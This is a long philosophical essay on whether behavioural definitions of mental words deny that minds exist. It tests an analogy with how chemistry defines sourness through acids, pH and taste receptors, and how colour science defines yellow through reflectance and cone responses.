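# Do Behavioural Definitions of Belief and Desire Deny That They Exist? The Comparison with Sour and Yellow

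## What the comparison with lemons claims

Behaviourism in philosophy is the view that everyday mental words, such as "believes", "wants" and "is angry", describe how a creature behaves and how it would behave in other conditions. On this view, someone who says that the dog wants to go out is talking about how it scratches at the door and how it would run into the garden if someone opened the door, not about a private event behind the scratching. The view developed alongside a movement in psychology of the same name, which John B. Watson started in 1913 and B. F. Skinner later led. Its members studied what people and animals do and explained it without appealing to inner experience. Few people now call themselves behaviourists, but the definitions still matter because anyone who asks whether a crab or a machine believes something has to say what would count as believing it, and behaviour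 is often all that anyone can check.

Critics have complained from the start that behaviourists leave out the mind. Larry Hauser calls this the "Ur-Objection" in *Behaviorism*, his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, and repeats the old joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine. How am I?" In *The Problem of Consciousness* (1967), a printed debate with Skinner, Brand Blanshard imagines a behaviourist at the dentist. The dentist warns of pain and offers cocaine, and the patient accepts, so he clearly wants to avert something. Blanshard argues that if behaviourism is right, this must be a movement of matter in the patient's body, and nothing about it as a movement makes it worse than a million others. If the patient admits that he wants to avert the pain, he has given up behaviourism, and if he denies it, his own conduct refutes him. Blanshard raised the same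 objection about desire, saying that on Skinner's view nobody in the audience had come because they wanted to hear the discussion.

Skinner is hard to defend against the charge of denying that mental states exist. He agreed that ideas, motives and feelings have no part in determining conduct, and he held that it adds nothing to say that a pigeon pecks a disk because it knows food will come. He was advising against using knowing as an explanation more than he was defining it. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom philosophers often count as a behaviourist of a different sort, anticipated the charge and rejected it. He wrote that it can look as if he had denied mental processes, but added, "And naturally we don't want to deny them."

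Can a behaviourist define the words by behaviour and still keep what they stand for? Defenders who think so point to lemons. Chemists tie sourness to acid (pH is the familiar measure) and colour scientists tie yellow to light, yet people go on calling lemons sour and yellow, and rightly. The lemon comparison, set out in steps, runs like this:

1. Science defines "sour" and "yellow" in physical terms.
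2. Nobody infers from this that lemons are not sour or not yellow.
3. Behavioural definitions of mental words are like those physical definitions in the way that matters.
4. So behavioural definitions of mental words do not deny that anyone believes, wants or feels anything.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, but step 2 is also open to doubt. As worded, it only describes what people infer, while the argument needs them to be right. Some people also do draw the inference. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that physical science had "all but eliminated" such qualities from its picture of the external world. Blanshard made much the same point in the debate itself, saying that physics since Newton has moved the reds and yellows of the rainbow into the minds of the people looking at it. For anyone who agrees with him, the comparison backfires, because yellow can still be in the mind if it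 is not in the lemon, but it is unclear where wanting could be if it is not in the mind.

In *Basic Sensible Qualities and the Structure of Appearance*, Byrne and Hilbert argue that if colours and tastes are properties of anything, they are properties of things like lemons and drops of lemon juice. They also find it puzzling that Hayek, who denies that things in the external world have these qualities, is so sure that sensations have them, when he could as well have said that nothing does.

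Some defenders add a further step, claiming that anything that meets the behavioural definition of a mental word, human or not, literally has the state. Coelho (2025) fully accepts this step in *Seven anti-behaviorist cases*, a combative blog post. On this view, a Martian who acts just as people do but has utterly different insides feels pain and anger, a language model that consistently displays frustration feels frustration, and a being that produces all its behaviour by looking up stored answers in a giant table also has the feelings it displays. Similarly, if acid is all there is to sourness, vinegar is as literally sour as lemon juice. But this step does not follow from the four above, which defend a definition only against the accusation that it denies minds exist. The further step needs the definition to be complete, so that nothing else is necessary for having the state. A definition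 could be compatible with the existence of minds and still apply to things that lack them.

### Tests, tendencies and what words pick out

The idea of defining a word by a test owes much to the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) explained what we mean by an object's length by describing how we measure it. We lay a measuring rod on the object so that their ends coincide, mark where the rod's other end falls, move the rod along in a straight line until its first end sits on the mark, and repeat, counting the rod lengths. He held that the concept of length involves nothing more than these operations and is "synonymous" with them. An operational definition like this one gives a word's meaning by the tests or measurements that decide whether the word applies.

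Astronomers cannot measure the distance to a star with a rod, so they must use other operations. Bridgman concluded that the two sets of operations define two concepts, which strictly ought to have two names. He also held that a term has no meaning if no operation corresponds to it. Newton had written of an absolute time that flows without regard to anything external. Since every way of measuring time turns out to be relative, Bridgman said that absolute time is meaningless, rather than that it does not exist.

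That replacement bears on the charge of denial. A behaviourist who treats "wants" as Bridgman treated time tells the critic that the question of whether there is a hidden want has no content, which is different from saying that there is none. Coelho similarly writes that there cannot be any question whether a language model is "really experiencing" what it displays. The critic may find this reply little better than a denial.

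According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman probably never meant to offer a universal theory of meaning, and philosophers and psychologists commonly regard the doctrine that grew out of his book as extreme and outmoded. Even Skinner wrote, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, that the word "synonymous" "cannot be taken literally".

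Definitions of mental words can be looser than Carl Hempel's, which stayed close to tests. Gilbert Ryle used dispositions, which are tendencies to do something if certain conditions arise. Salt, for example, is soluble even when dry. A dispositional definition explains a mental word by what a person it applies to would do in various conditions. On such a definition, someone can want a new job even while asleep.

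Whether a definition of either sort keeps the thing defined or gets rid of it is a question about reference, the relation between a word and what it picks out. To propose an elimination is to claim that a word picks out nothing. For example, "witch", in the sense of someone with magic powers, picks out nothing. A reduction is instead the claim that the thing is real and is nothing over and above something described in other terms.

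When physicists explain something in new terms, they sometimes keep the old thing and sometimes drop it. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1985) says that the note middle A is an oscillation in air pressure at 440 hertz, which does not mean that the note doesn't exist. But physicists dropped caloric, the fluid that once explained heat, when newer physics reproduced much of what the caloric theory could explain without any such fluid. Churchland thinks the outcome depends on how smoothly the old theory maps on to the new one. Physicists can identify the old thing with the new if most of the old principles have close counterparts, but they drop what the old theory described if it was badly wrong. He thinks the everyday theory of the mind might yet prove as wrong as the caloric theory, so the fact that science usually keeps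 the things it explains does not show that beliefs and desires exist.

Paul Feyerabend went further and held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, that common-sense mental notions are essentially non-physical, so that if everything is physical, there are no mental states as common sense understands them. Blanshard could accept that conditional and argue that, since there plainly are mental states, not everything is physical. Both men need the premise that a mental word means something no physical fact could be. The lemon comparison is meant to weaken that premise by pointing to words that once seemed just as remote from physics.

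### Analysis, discovery and proposal

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "definition" to mean different things. An example is the sentence "An animal wants water if and only if it tends to do what will get it water." When Rex, a dog, noses at an empty bowl, a critic objects that this sentence eliminates his desire for water.

If the sentence is an analysis of what speakers mean, the critic is wrong, because "Rex wants water" was always about the tendency, and Rex has it. The defender then needs evidence about usage. If competent speakers say that a paralysed dog beside the bowl also wants water, the analysis needs at least a qualification ("would, if able"). Coelho offers his behaviourism as an analysis of this kind. He argues that people coined the mental words when they had no access to one another's insides, and that they still almost never have any, so the words cannot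 primarily be about insides.

It might instead be a discovery about what "wants" picks out. The blog essay *Heat vs. Motion* gives the standard model. "Heat" and "motion" differ in meaning, and a person can know a great deal about each without connecting them. Sadi Carnot worked out the principle of the most efficient possible heat engine in 1824 while working within the caloric theory. Yet the two words refer to the same thing (strictly, heat is the jostling of an object's particles, since a spinning cold flywheel is still cold). Nobody could have learned this, or that the morning star is the evening star, just by inspecting their own concepts. The answer to the critic is then that wanting exists and has turned out to be a behavioural tendency. But this answer depends on the evidence. Research might have shown instead that "wants" picks out a brain state that causes the tendency, or that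 it picks out nothing.

The sentence could also be a proposal to use "wants" this way in the laboratory from now on. A proposal cannot be false, so it cannot refute anyone. Rex wants water in the new sense, but whether he wants it in the old sense is still an open question. Blanshard takes his opponents to be making proposals, and he has a good argument against them. A behaviourist who gives the name "rage" to a kind of behaviour must choose which kind. He chooses the behaviour that normally expresses rage, not the drooping that expresses sorrow, and so he relies on the old meaning to define the new one.

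So Blanshard attacks a proposal and Coelho defends an analysis, which is why it is no surprise that neither convinces the other. The chemistry of lemons looks like a discovery instead. Coelho's principle also makes the lemon example hard for him to use. The first people to call a lemon sour had no more access to hydrogen ions than to brain states, so by his reasoning the ordinary word "sour" cannot primarily mean anything about hydrogen ions. He allows specialists to give old words extended meanings, and he would have to treat the chemist's "sour" as one of these. Anyone who thinks that people complaining of the heat were referring to molecular motion, centuries before they knew about it, has reason to doubt that the principle determines what a word refers to.

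Step 3 has another weakness. In *Behaviorism Re-Refuted*, McGinn likens behaviourism to treating what people see of the stars with the naked eye as the nature of the stars. Chemists started with a taste and looked for its cause, whereas a behavioural definition of "wants" goes no further than the effects. That difference may not matter, but a defender has to argue for that, since the comparison with lemons doesn't establish it.

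### What "sour" can mean

The chemists who defined "sour" could have been defining any of three things. The first is the sensation someone has on biting into the fruit. The second is the juice's power to cause that sensation in ordinary tasters. The third is the chemical ground of that power, which is whatever in the juice gives it that effect. Byrne and Hilbert note that, to a first approximation, the receptors for sourness respond to hydrogen ions. Numbing one person's tongue removes that person's sensation, but the juice keeps both its power and its ions. The lemon never had the sensation, because lemons do not taste anything.

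Writers on perception often slide between these senses. Byrne and Hilbert quote a psychologist who wrote in 1933 that a sensation itself can be red, yellow or bitter, and they insist on distinguishing the quality of the object from any event in the perceiver. They also quote the physicist Max Planck, who wrote in the 1920s that the physical definitions of sound and colour no longer had any connection with immediate perception. Planck's remark supports step 1 but also limits it, because the physicists defined what exists outside the perceiver and not the sensation, which is what worries Blanshard's patient in the dentist's chair.

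These senses can lead people to argue even when they agree on the facts. If a tree falls in a forest with nobody near, does it make a sound? One person says yes, meaning vibrations in the air, and another says no, meaning an experience of hearing. Both agree that the air shook and that nobody heard it, so without the word "sound" they would have nothing left to argue about. A reader of *Heat vs. Motion* started a similar argument by objecting that frozen mustard and red peppers have heat that owes nothing to molecular motion, and got the reply "That's not heat, that's pain".

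Sometimes the argument over Rex is also only about a word, with one party using "wants" for the tendency and the other for a feeling. But dropping the disputed word settles the argument about the tree because both people accept that there are vibrations and that there are experiences. Blanshard and Skinner would still disagree without the word "pain". Blanshard thinks a toothache involves an event distinct from every movement of matter, and Skinner thinks there is only one kind of stuff and that no such event occurs.

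## How chemistry defines sourness and what pH leaves out

The lemon comparison starts from the claim that science has defined "sour" in physical terms, but chemists have instead defined "acid", and have done so several times. The two words were once very close in meaning. Thyssen (2023), in *Are Acids Natural Kinds?*, traces "acid" to the Latin *acere*, "to be sour". If their meanings are still close, a definition of "acid" will do as a definition of "sour", but otherwise step 1 of the comparison is doubtful.

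### From sour things to hydrogen

According to Ruthenberg and Chang's *Acidity: Modes of Characterization and Quantification* (2017), vinegar was the first known acid, and people long took every sour plant acid to be a form of it. Distillers later made sulphuric, nitric and hydrochloric acid by heating salts. Like vinegar, these acids tasted sour, attacked metals and turned blue vegetable dyes such as litmus red. By the late eighteenth century, chemists usually defined acids by such properties, still including taste.

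Chemists could use litmus to identify acids without tasting them, even dangerous ones such as sulphuric acid. On Bridgman's strict view, tasting and dipping litmus are different operations and so define different concepts. Chemists instead treated a sour taste and a change in litmus as signs of one kind of substance, and looked for what its members had in common.

In 1686 Nicolas Lemery explained acids by the shape of their particles, which he thought were pointed. He thought tasting an acid was enough to show this, since "it pricks the tongue like any thing keen and finely cut". In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier instead explained acids by an element he thought they all contained. He named it oxygen, from Greek words for "sour" and "generate". The German name is still *Sauerstoff*, "sour stuff".

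Lavoisier was wrong that oxygen makes substances acidic. Oxygen does not taste sour, and hydrochloric acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. Humphry Davy argued in 1810 that hydrogen was the essential element in acids, and in 1838 Justus von Liebig narrowed this to hydrogen that a metal can replace.

When Lavoisier's theory failed, nobody concluded that there were no acids or that vinegar had never been sour. Ruthenberg and Chang stress how little the practical knowledge of acids depended on theories about them. Chemists had samples of acids and several ways of recognising them, so they could reject a theory of acids without doubting that acids existed. This part of the history does support the lemon comparison. It also shows that "acid" did not mean "substance containing oxygen", even when the best chemists believed that all acids contained oxygen.

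### Three definitions of an acid

In 1887 Svante Arrhenius defined an acid as a substance that forms hydrogen ions when it dissolves in water. A hydrogen ion is a hydrogen atom that has lost its only electron. This leaves a bare proton, so chemists use "hydrogen ion" and "proton" interchangeably. Hydrogen chloride is an acid by this definition because it splits into hydrogen ions and chloride ions in water.

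In 1923, Johannes Brønsted and Thomas Lowry defined an acid as a substance that donates a proton to another substance, whether or not water is present. When hydrogen chloride gas reacts with ammonia gas to form solid ammonium chloride, the hydrogen chloride is an acid by this definition because it gives the ammonia a proton. It is not an acid by Arrhenius's definition, which requires water. *Hasok Chang on the nature of acids* (Scerri, 2022) describes a reaction in which acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is a base because it accepts a proton from hydrochloric acid. Under the Brønsted-Lowry definition, then, whether a substance is an acid depends partly on what it is reacting with.

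In the same year, G. N. Lewis published a different definition, under which an acid is anything that accepts a pair of electrons. A hydrogen ion can do this because it has no electrons and has room for two. Boron trifluoride can too, as can a chromium ion, which takes electron pairs from cyanide. Neither contains hydrogen, so neither has a proton to give, and they are acids under Lewis's definition but not under Brønsted and Lowry's.

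Lemery and Lavoisier defined acids by what they are made of. Thyssen, following the philosopher Alexandru Manafu, points out that the modern definitions instead define acids by what they do in reactions. This makes the modern definitions a closer parallel to behavioural definitions of mental words than pH is. Hydrogen chloride in a sealed flask is not donating protons, but it is still an acid because it would donate them if someone let in some ammonia, much as a person who wants a new job still wants one while asleep.

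Manafu and Thyssen disagree about whether a common structure explains how acids behave. Manafu thinks many different structures can produce this behaviour. Thyssen replies that all acids have, or can supply, an empty low-energy orbital, which is a vacant place for a pair of electrons. If Thyssen is right, chemists first defined acids by their behaviour and then found a single structure that explains it. The definition gives behaviourists some support, but the discovery suggests that there may also be something behind "wants" that explains the behaviour.

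### What a pH value counts

The Danish chemist Søren Sørensen introduced pH in 1909 as a convenient way to write down how many hydrogen ions a solution contains. In its modern form,

pH = −log₁₀(a),

where a is the activity of the hydrogen ions. Activity is roughly their effective concentration. Ions attract one another and gather water molecules around them, so in a crowded solution they behave as if there were fewer of them. Scerri gives figures for hydrochloric acid. At 0.0005 moles per litre (a mole is a fixed, very large number of particles), concentration alone predicts a pH of 3.30 and the measured value is 3.31. At 0.4 moles per litre the prediction is 0.40 and the measured value is 0.52.

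Lemon juice has a pH of about 2.3, which means it contains about 10^−2.3, or 0.005, moles of hydrogen ions per litre. Pure water has a pH of 7, or 0.0000001 moles per litre, so lemon juice has about 50,000 times as many hydrogen ions per litre. The minus sign in the formula means that a lower pH is more acidic, and the logarithm means that each pH step of one is a tenfold change in concentration.

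What this number leaves out is acid that has not yet split. A strong acid such as hydrochloric acid splits completely in water. Weak acids, which include the acids in vinegar and lemons, split only in part, and pH registers only the hydrogen ions that have come loose. Scerri sets up the calculation for acetic acid at one mole per litre. If x is the concentration of hydrogen ions, then

x² / (1 − x) = 0.000018,

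and solving this gives x of about 0.0042, or a pH of about 2.4. Fewer than one molecule in 200 has given up its proton. Hydrochloric acid reaches the same pH at about 0.0042 moles per litre, so two glasses can give the same reading on a pH meter although one contains more than 200 times as much acid as the other.

Citric acid behaves in a similar way. Mi, Mack and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular and cellular basis of acid taste sensation in Drosophila*, listed the pH of each recipe for sour fruit-fly food. When they raised the citric acid a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1 mole per litre, the pH fell from 3.3 to 2.0, which is about a twentyfold increase in hydrogen ions. Shi, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Progress in the Study of Taste Characteristics*, put lemons in a group of fruits with about 5.6 to 51 grams of citric acid per kilogram. At the top of that range, a litre of juice would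 contain roughly a quarter of a mole of citric acid, or about fifty citric acid molecules for every loose hydrogen ion.

### Equal pH, unequal sourness

Two drinks with the same pH often differ in sourness, so "sour" does not mean "low pH". *Acid and Alkali Taste Sensation* (Pandey, Shrestha and Lee, 2023) reports that people can find weak acids more sour than strong ones at the same pH. Acetic and citric acid, for example, both taste more sour than a strong mineral acid at the same pH. Recordings from taste nerves do not reliably follow pH either.

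The weak acids also differ from one another in sourness. *Ingredients to Mask the Aversive Taste of Medicines*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 24 people tasted solutions of five organic acids, each with 4 per cent acid by weight and a pH of 3.6. The tasters found acetic acid the most sour, then malic acid (the main acid in apples), then tartaric and lactic acid, which tied, and citric acid the least sour.

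All the solutions had the same pH, so pH cannot explain that order. The number of molecules explains some of it. Acetic acid molecules are light, so a 4 per cent solution has about 0.67 moles per litre, compared with 0.21 for citric acid. But the malic acid solution tasted more sour than the lactic acid solution, even though it had only about 0.30 moles per litre and the lactic acid had about 0.44. There were only twenty-four tasters, and a bigger panel might well reverse the order of a couple of acids ranked next to each other. The definition would still fail if even one pair of solutions with equal pH reliably differed in sourness.

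Acid that has not split affects sourness partly because it can get into cells. A hydrogen ion has an electric charge and cannot easily cross the fatty membrane around a cell, but a whole molecule of acetic acid has no charge and can. Once inside, it splits and makes the cell's interior more acidic. Acids that dissolve more readily in fat cross more easily, and the 2026 review suggests that they may taste more sour for that reason. Whole molecules can also replace hydrogen ions that saliva neutralises, by splitting to release more. This cannot happen in a solution of hydrochloric acid, where every molecule has already split.

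Experiments on rats support the idea of separate routes. *Differential Effect of TRPV1 Modulators on Neural and Behavioral Responses*, a 2024 review, describes recordings from the chorda tympani, a nerve that carries taste signals from the front of the tongue. Zinc suppressed the nerve's response to hydrochloric acid, more strongly at higher doses, but not its response to acetic acid. This would be expected if loose hydrogen ions enter taste cells through a channel that zinc blocks, while acetic acid passes through the membrane.

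### How the tongue detects acid

Each taste bud has 80 to 100 mature cells, and the ones that respond to acid are the type III cells. Researchers took a long time to find the part of these cells that detects acid. The protein PKD2L1, once a promising candidate, is a marker for the acid-sensing cells but does not detect the acid itself. According to *Sensing Senses* (von Molitor, Riedel and colleagues, 2020), when researchers killed the taste cells that contain PKD2L1, the animals' taste nerves stopped responding to acid, but mice that kept the cells and lacked only the protein could still sense sourness.

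The better candidate came from Tu, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *An Evolutionarily Conserved Gene Family Encodes Proton-Selective Ion Channels*. They compared gene activity in mouse taste cells and identified OTOP1, a protein that biologists already knew from the inner ear, where it helps form the tiny crystals that animals use to sense gravity. It turned out to be a channel that admits protons and very little else. The current account of what happens next, as Miller-Kasprzak and Bogdański (2026), in *Genetic Variants Influencing Taste Perception and Food Preferences*, set it out, goes like this:

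1. Protons enter a type III cell through OTOP1 and make its interior more acidic.
2. The extra acidity blocks channels through which potassium normally flows out of the cell.
3. The voltage across the cell's membrane changes, and this opens other channels, which admit calcium.
4. The calcium triggers the release of serotonin, and the serotonin activates a nerve fibre leading towards the brain.

Weak acids can also act at step 2, because their molecules cross the membrane and split inside the cell, which blocks the same potassium channels. *Bitter taste receptors*, a December 2025 review, therefore lists the proton channel and the acid that diffuses into the cell as the two components of sour detection.

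Teng, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Cellular and neural responses to sour stimuli require the proton channel Otop1*, found that the taste cells and taste nerves of mice need OTOP1 to respond normally to acid. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Sour Sensing from the Tongue to the Brain*, found that removing the channel abolished the acid responses of the sour-sensing cells. When the team added OTOP1 to cells that normally respond to sweet things, those cells began to respond to acid as well.

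Yet mice without OTOP1 still avoid acid. Acid also irritates the trigeminal nerve, which carries pain and the burn of chilli from the mouth, and this irritation is enough to make a mouse avoid it. *The role of GABA in modulation of taste signaling* (2024) describes the experiment that separated the effects of taste and irritation. Mice without OTOP1 avoided acid about as much as normal mice, and so did mice whose trigeminal neurons had been disabled by a toxin. Mice with both deficits avoided it less. *Dual functions of SNAP25 in mouse taste buds* (2025) reports the same pattern with a different deletion. Mice still avoided acid after researchers removed SNAP25, a protein that helps cells release their chemical signals, from their taste cells. The aversion to weak solutions of hydrochloric and citric acid dropped only in mice that also lacked TRPV1, the trigeminal nerve's receptor for burning.

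Miller-Kasprzak and Bogdański write that a mouse without OTOP1 cannot recognise sour taste. They may be right, but nobody could tell from watching the mouse refuse acid. This is a problem for anyone who would define "tastes sour to the mouse" as "the mouse avoids it". A careful behaviourist can reply that the mouse's disposition includes more than one response to one drink. It also includes what the mouse would do with its trigeminal nerve out of action, and in that condition mice with and without OTOP1 do behave differently.

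"Sour" cannot mean "activates OTOP1" either. *The proton channel OTOP1 is a sensor* (2023) shows that type III cells also use the channel to detect ammonium chloride, the salt in Scandinavian salty liquorice, even though its solutions are only slightly acidic. *Functional characterization of the bovine sour taste receptor Otopetrin 1 (OTOP1)* (2026) reports that OTOP1 is not strictly confined to the sour-sensing cells. Most of this evidence comes from mice, although biologists believe that OTOP1 is the main sour receptor in humans too.

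### Chang and Scerri on what holds "acid" together

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang thinks the everyday concept of acidity unites chemistry's three definitions and the pH meter, which fits only some of them. *Acidity: The Persistence of the Everyday in the Scientific* (2012) argues that the scientific concept has no unity of its own. The Brønsted–Lowry and Lewis definitions coexist, and pH corresponds directly only to the former. The ordinary idea of sour, corrosive stuff that turns litmus red has lasted.

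Chang's case depends on a real break between Lewis and his predecessors. According to Chang, the proton-donor definition and Lewis's electron-pair definition cover overlapping sets of substances, and neither set contains the other. For example, hydrochloric acid is the standard proton donor, but a molecule of hydrogen chloride has no empty orbital in which to accept a pair of electrons. If the loose hydrogen ion is said to accept them instead, then the ion is acidic rather than hydrochloric acid, which is not how anyone talks. Chang adds that Lewis acids with no protons to donate lack any precise measure, because a pH meter cannot measure them.

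Scerri, a chemist and philosopher, thinks Chang's philosophical claims go further than the chemistry supports. Hydrochloric acid is acidic in water, where it has already released hydrogen ions, and those ions do have an empty orbital. Every Brønsted–Lowry acid is therefore also a Lewis acid. Lewis generalised the older definition, much as chemists widened "oxidation" from combining with oxygen to losing electrons. To measure the strength of a Lewis acid such as a chromium ion, chemists can let it react with cyanide and compare the amount of product with the amount of reactants left. The ratio is the stability constant, and the larger it is, the stronger the acid.

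Scerri clearly has the better argument on measurement, though with a concession. The strength of a Lewis acid depends on the base it reacts with, so there is no single ranking of all Lewis acids, and chemists use several scales. Scerri is less convincing on hydrogen chloride gas, first offering its reaction with dry ammonia as a case in which it acts as an acid, then insisting that it is not acidic until it reacts with water or a similar solvent. But the main point about the two sets still holds, and Thyssen reaches the same conclusion by a separate argument about orbitals.

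It hardly matters for the lemon comparison who is right about the break, because on either view defining "acid" is no longer the same as defining "sour". If Chang is right, scientific acidity depends on the everyday concept and so cannot have replaced it. If Scerri is right, chemists have extended "acid" to boron trifluoride and chromium ions for reasons unrelated to taste, and Scerri says that the modern view "transcends the layperson's view".

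Step 1 is therefore too strong. Chemists and biologists have explained in considerable detail why lemons taste sour, without replacing the word "sour" with a pH value. When a pH meter and a panel of tasters disagree about which of two drinks is more sour, researchers believe the tasters and look for what the meter did not measure. A defender of behavioural definitions can still use this history as an example of science explaining a quality without denying it. But "wants water" is supposed to *mean* a tendency to go and get water, and the chemistry of lemons is not a precedent for that kind of claim.

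## How colour science defines yellow and whether lemons have it

Many people who study colour professionally share Hayek and Blanshard's doubt about step 2 of the lemon comparison, and conclude from the science that lemons are not yellow. Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, argue that tomatoes really are red, but admit that most colour scientists probably disagree. One of the textbooks they quote, by the psychologist Stephen Palmer, teaches that "there is no color independent of an observer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Galileo, Boyle, Descartes, Newton, Young, Maxwell and Helmholtz among the physicists who held that objects lack colour, at least in a crucial sense. Most students in the room at an MIT philosophy lecture also agreed in a poll that colours are an illusion, according to the course's *Map of Lecture 20*.

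A defender of the comparison must therefore argue that all these people are wrong. Some may be confusing the lemon's colour with the event of seeing it, like the psychologist who wrote that sensations can be yellow. Others may be confusing a property with what it takes to detect it. In Byrne and Hilbert's example, a thermostat must have the right setting to detect that a room is below 65°F, but nobody thinks the temperature depends on thermostats.

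There is also an argument against yellow lemons that involves neither confusion:

1. Science can explain why a lemon looks yellow by how its skin reflects light and how eyes and brains respond.
2. That explanation never mentions the lemon's being yellow.
3. So there is no reason to think that the lemon is yellow.

The problem is in the second line. An explanation can mention a thing under another name. A cook who blames the sodium chloride, for example, has mentioned the salt. So if one of the properties in the scientific explanation *is* yellowness, the explanation does mention yellowness. Whether the second line is true therefore depends on whether any of those properties qualifies as yellowness, and the most obvious candidate is a wavelength.

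### Why yellow is not a wavelength

Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre), running from violet through blue, green, yellow and orange to red. Light of about 580 nanometres looks yellow when seen by itself, but that isn't enough to define yellow as light of that wavelength.

Lemons do not fit this definition. A lemon's skin absorbs most violet and blue light and reflects most of the rest, including red. The part of the spectrum that looks yellow by itself is only about 20 nanometres wide, while a lemon reflects strongly across about 200, so in evenly mixed white light roughly nine tenths of the light it reflects is of other colours. A fruit that reflected only the yellow band would look very dark next to a real lemon, because it would send back so little light. A lemon in the dark reflects no light, though few people think it stops being yellow.

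The definition fails even for lights. Optometrists test colour vision with an anomaloscope, which shows a disc split into two halves. One half contains a single yellow light, usually of 589 nanometres, whose brightness the person can adjust. The other contains a mixture of red light (about 670 nanometres) and green light (about 546), and the person can adjust the proportions. With the right settings, the line between the halves disappears and the whole disc looks the same yellow, although one half contains no light near 580 nanometres. Phone screens work in the same way, displaying a photograph of a lemon mostly with tiny red and green lights.

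The match works because of the cones, the cells in the retina that respond to colour in good light. The three types, L, M and S, are most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. As an essay on colour in Boston Review explains, a cone is more likely to respond to some wavelengths than to others, but its response is the same whichever wavelength triggers it. One cone therefore carries almost no information about wavelength, and the brain has to compare the responses of the different types.

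Illustrative round numbers show how two different lights can produce the same comparison. S-cones hardly respond to any of the lights in the anomaloscope, so only the L- and M-cones matter.

- One unit of the green light produces a response of 5 in the L-cones and 9 in the M-cones.
- One unit of the red light produces 5 in the L-cones and 1 in the M-cones.
- The yellow light produces 10 in each.

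One unit of green plus one unit of red produces a response of 5 + 5 = 10 in the L cones and 9 + 1 = 10 in the M cones, the same as the yellow light. Because the cones respond identically to the two halves, later stages of the visual system can't distinguish them.

Someone who lacks either the L-cones or the M-cones has only one cone response to match, and can match the yellow to any mixture of red and green by changing the yellow's brightness. People whose L- or M-cones have an unusual sensitivity need more red or more green in the mixture than most people do. Whether two lights match therefore depends on the eye as well as the lights. Some eighteenth-century researchers knew that three coloured lights could be mixed to produce every colour, and wrongly concluded that there were three kinds of light. Thomas Young later realised that three colours are enough because the eye has three kinds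 of receptor.

Surfaces can match in the same way. Byrne and Hilbert plot four objects that look identical under one lamp, although they reflect quite different proportions of light across the spectrum. Some of them would no longer match under another lamp. Different physical processes can also produce the same colour, as Hardin (1984) shows with blue things in *Are 'Scientific' Objects Coloured?* The sky is blue because air scatters sunlight, sapphire because electrons move from iron to titanium, some beetles because of fine ridges on their shells, and the star Sirius because of its temperature. Hardin finds nothing they share except the light they send out, and even that light need not have the same mix of wavelengths.

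### Yellow as a type of reflectance

Byrne and Hilbert still think that yellow is a physical property of the lemon. They identify each colour with a type of reflectance, which is the proportion of light an object would reflect at each wavelength. Their best argument is that a lemon looks yellow both in sunlight and in a kitchen at night, although the light coming off it is very different, so vision seems to track something that stays the same when the lighting changes. The lemon's reflectance does stay the same, even in the dark.

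They can also deal with surfaces that match without reflecting alike. Yellow is a *type* of reflectance, and all the matching surfaces belong to the type. What puts a reflectance into it? In a simplified version of their answer, an object has some yellow in it if, under light with equal energy at every wavelength, it would send back light that stimulates the L- and M-cones together more than the S-cones. A lemon easily passes, since it absorbs most of the short-wavelength light to which S-cones respond. (For traffic lights and glasses of beer, the definition has to cover light that an object emits or lets through as well as light that it reflects.)

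This definition mentions human cones, but Byrne and Hilbert reply that whether a thing meets it doesn't depend on anybody having cones. Rubies, they say, would have been red even if humans had never evolved. That seems right. But without human eyes, nobody would have a reason to group these reflectances together, and Byrne and Hilbert agree that the grouping wouldn't interest a physicist. Chemists, by contrast, started from sour things and arrived at acids, a class of substances that matters in chemical reactions whether or not anyone tastes them.

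Hardin objects that reflectances lack the structure that colours have. Someone with a dial that selects one wavelength at a time can find a green that is neither yellowish nor bluish. If asked for an orange that is neither reddish nor yellowish, they will be puzzled, because every orange is both. Green, yellow, red and blue each have a pure shade of this kind, but orange does not. Hardin argues that this difference is essential to colours and that nothing in light or surfaces corresponds to it, so colours cannot be properties of either.

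The structure does correspond to something in the nervous system. In a simplified form of the standard theory, the visual system computes two differences from the cone responses:

- L − M, which makes a thing look reddish if positive and greenish if negative;
- (L + M) − S, which makes it look yellowish if positive and bluish if negative.

A light looks pure yellow when the first difference is zero and the second is positive. In the anomaloscope example, L and M are both 10 and S is about 0, so the differences are 0 and 20. People see orange when both differences are positive, which is why no orange is pure.

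Byrne and Hilbert answer Hardin by building these same comparisons into the colours. On their account, people see an orange thing as having roughly equal shares of red and yellow, and each share is a physical property that they define by how the thing's light would affect the cones. This gives physical properties the required structure. But much of Hardin's point still stands, because the structure comes from the human visual system, and another animal's visual system would pick out a different one.

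### Yellow as a power to look yellow

If what unites yellow things is their effect on people, perhaps being yellow is just having the power to look yellow to typical people in daylight. Philosophers usually trace this view to John Locke, although Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, think that Locke arguably held that nothing is coloured. A lemon keeps this power in a dark refrigerator, just as a glass on a shelf stays fragile. The view's great attraction is that it explains how sapphires and beetles can both be blue, since they can have the same power for quite different physical reasons.

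The philosopher Mark Johnston's counterexample is a shy chameleon. It is green in the dark, but it senses when someone is about to look at it and instantly turns red. It would look red to anyone who looked, so on this view it is red all along, which seems wrong. Saul Kripke gave an opposite case, a yellow thing that kills anyone who looks at it and so never looks yellow to anybody. Philosophers usually take Kripke's case to show that powers are more complicated than "it would look yellow if someone looked", and a defender can try the same reply to Johnston.

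Byrne and Hilbert object more simply that square things have the power to look square, yet nobody concludes that being square *is* that power. They ask why colour should be different. One answer, popular with a line of Oxford philosophers, is that people cannot conceive of colours apart from how they look. Allen (2007), in *The Mind-Independence of Colour*, replies that this gets ordinary thought wrong, because people distinguish the colour a thing has from the colour it appears to have in odd lighting, much as they see that a tilted penny is round. If Allen is right, colours may still be powers to look a certain way, but that view would correct what people ordinarily think about the colour of lemons.

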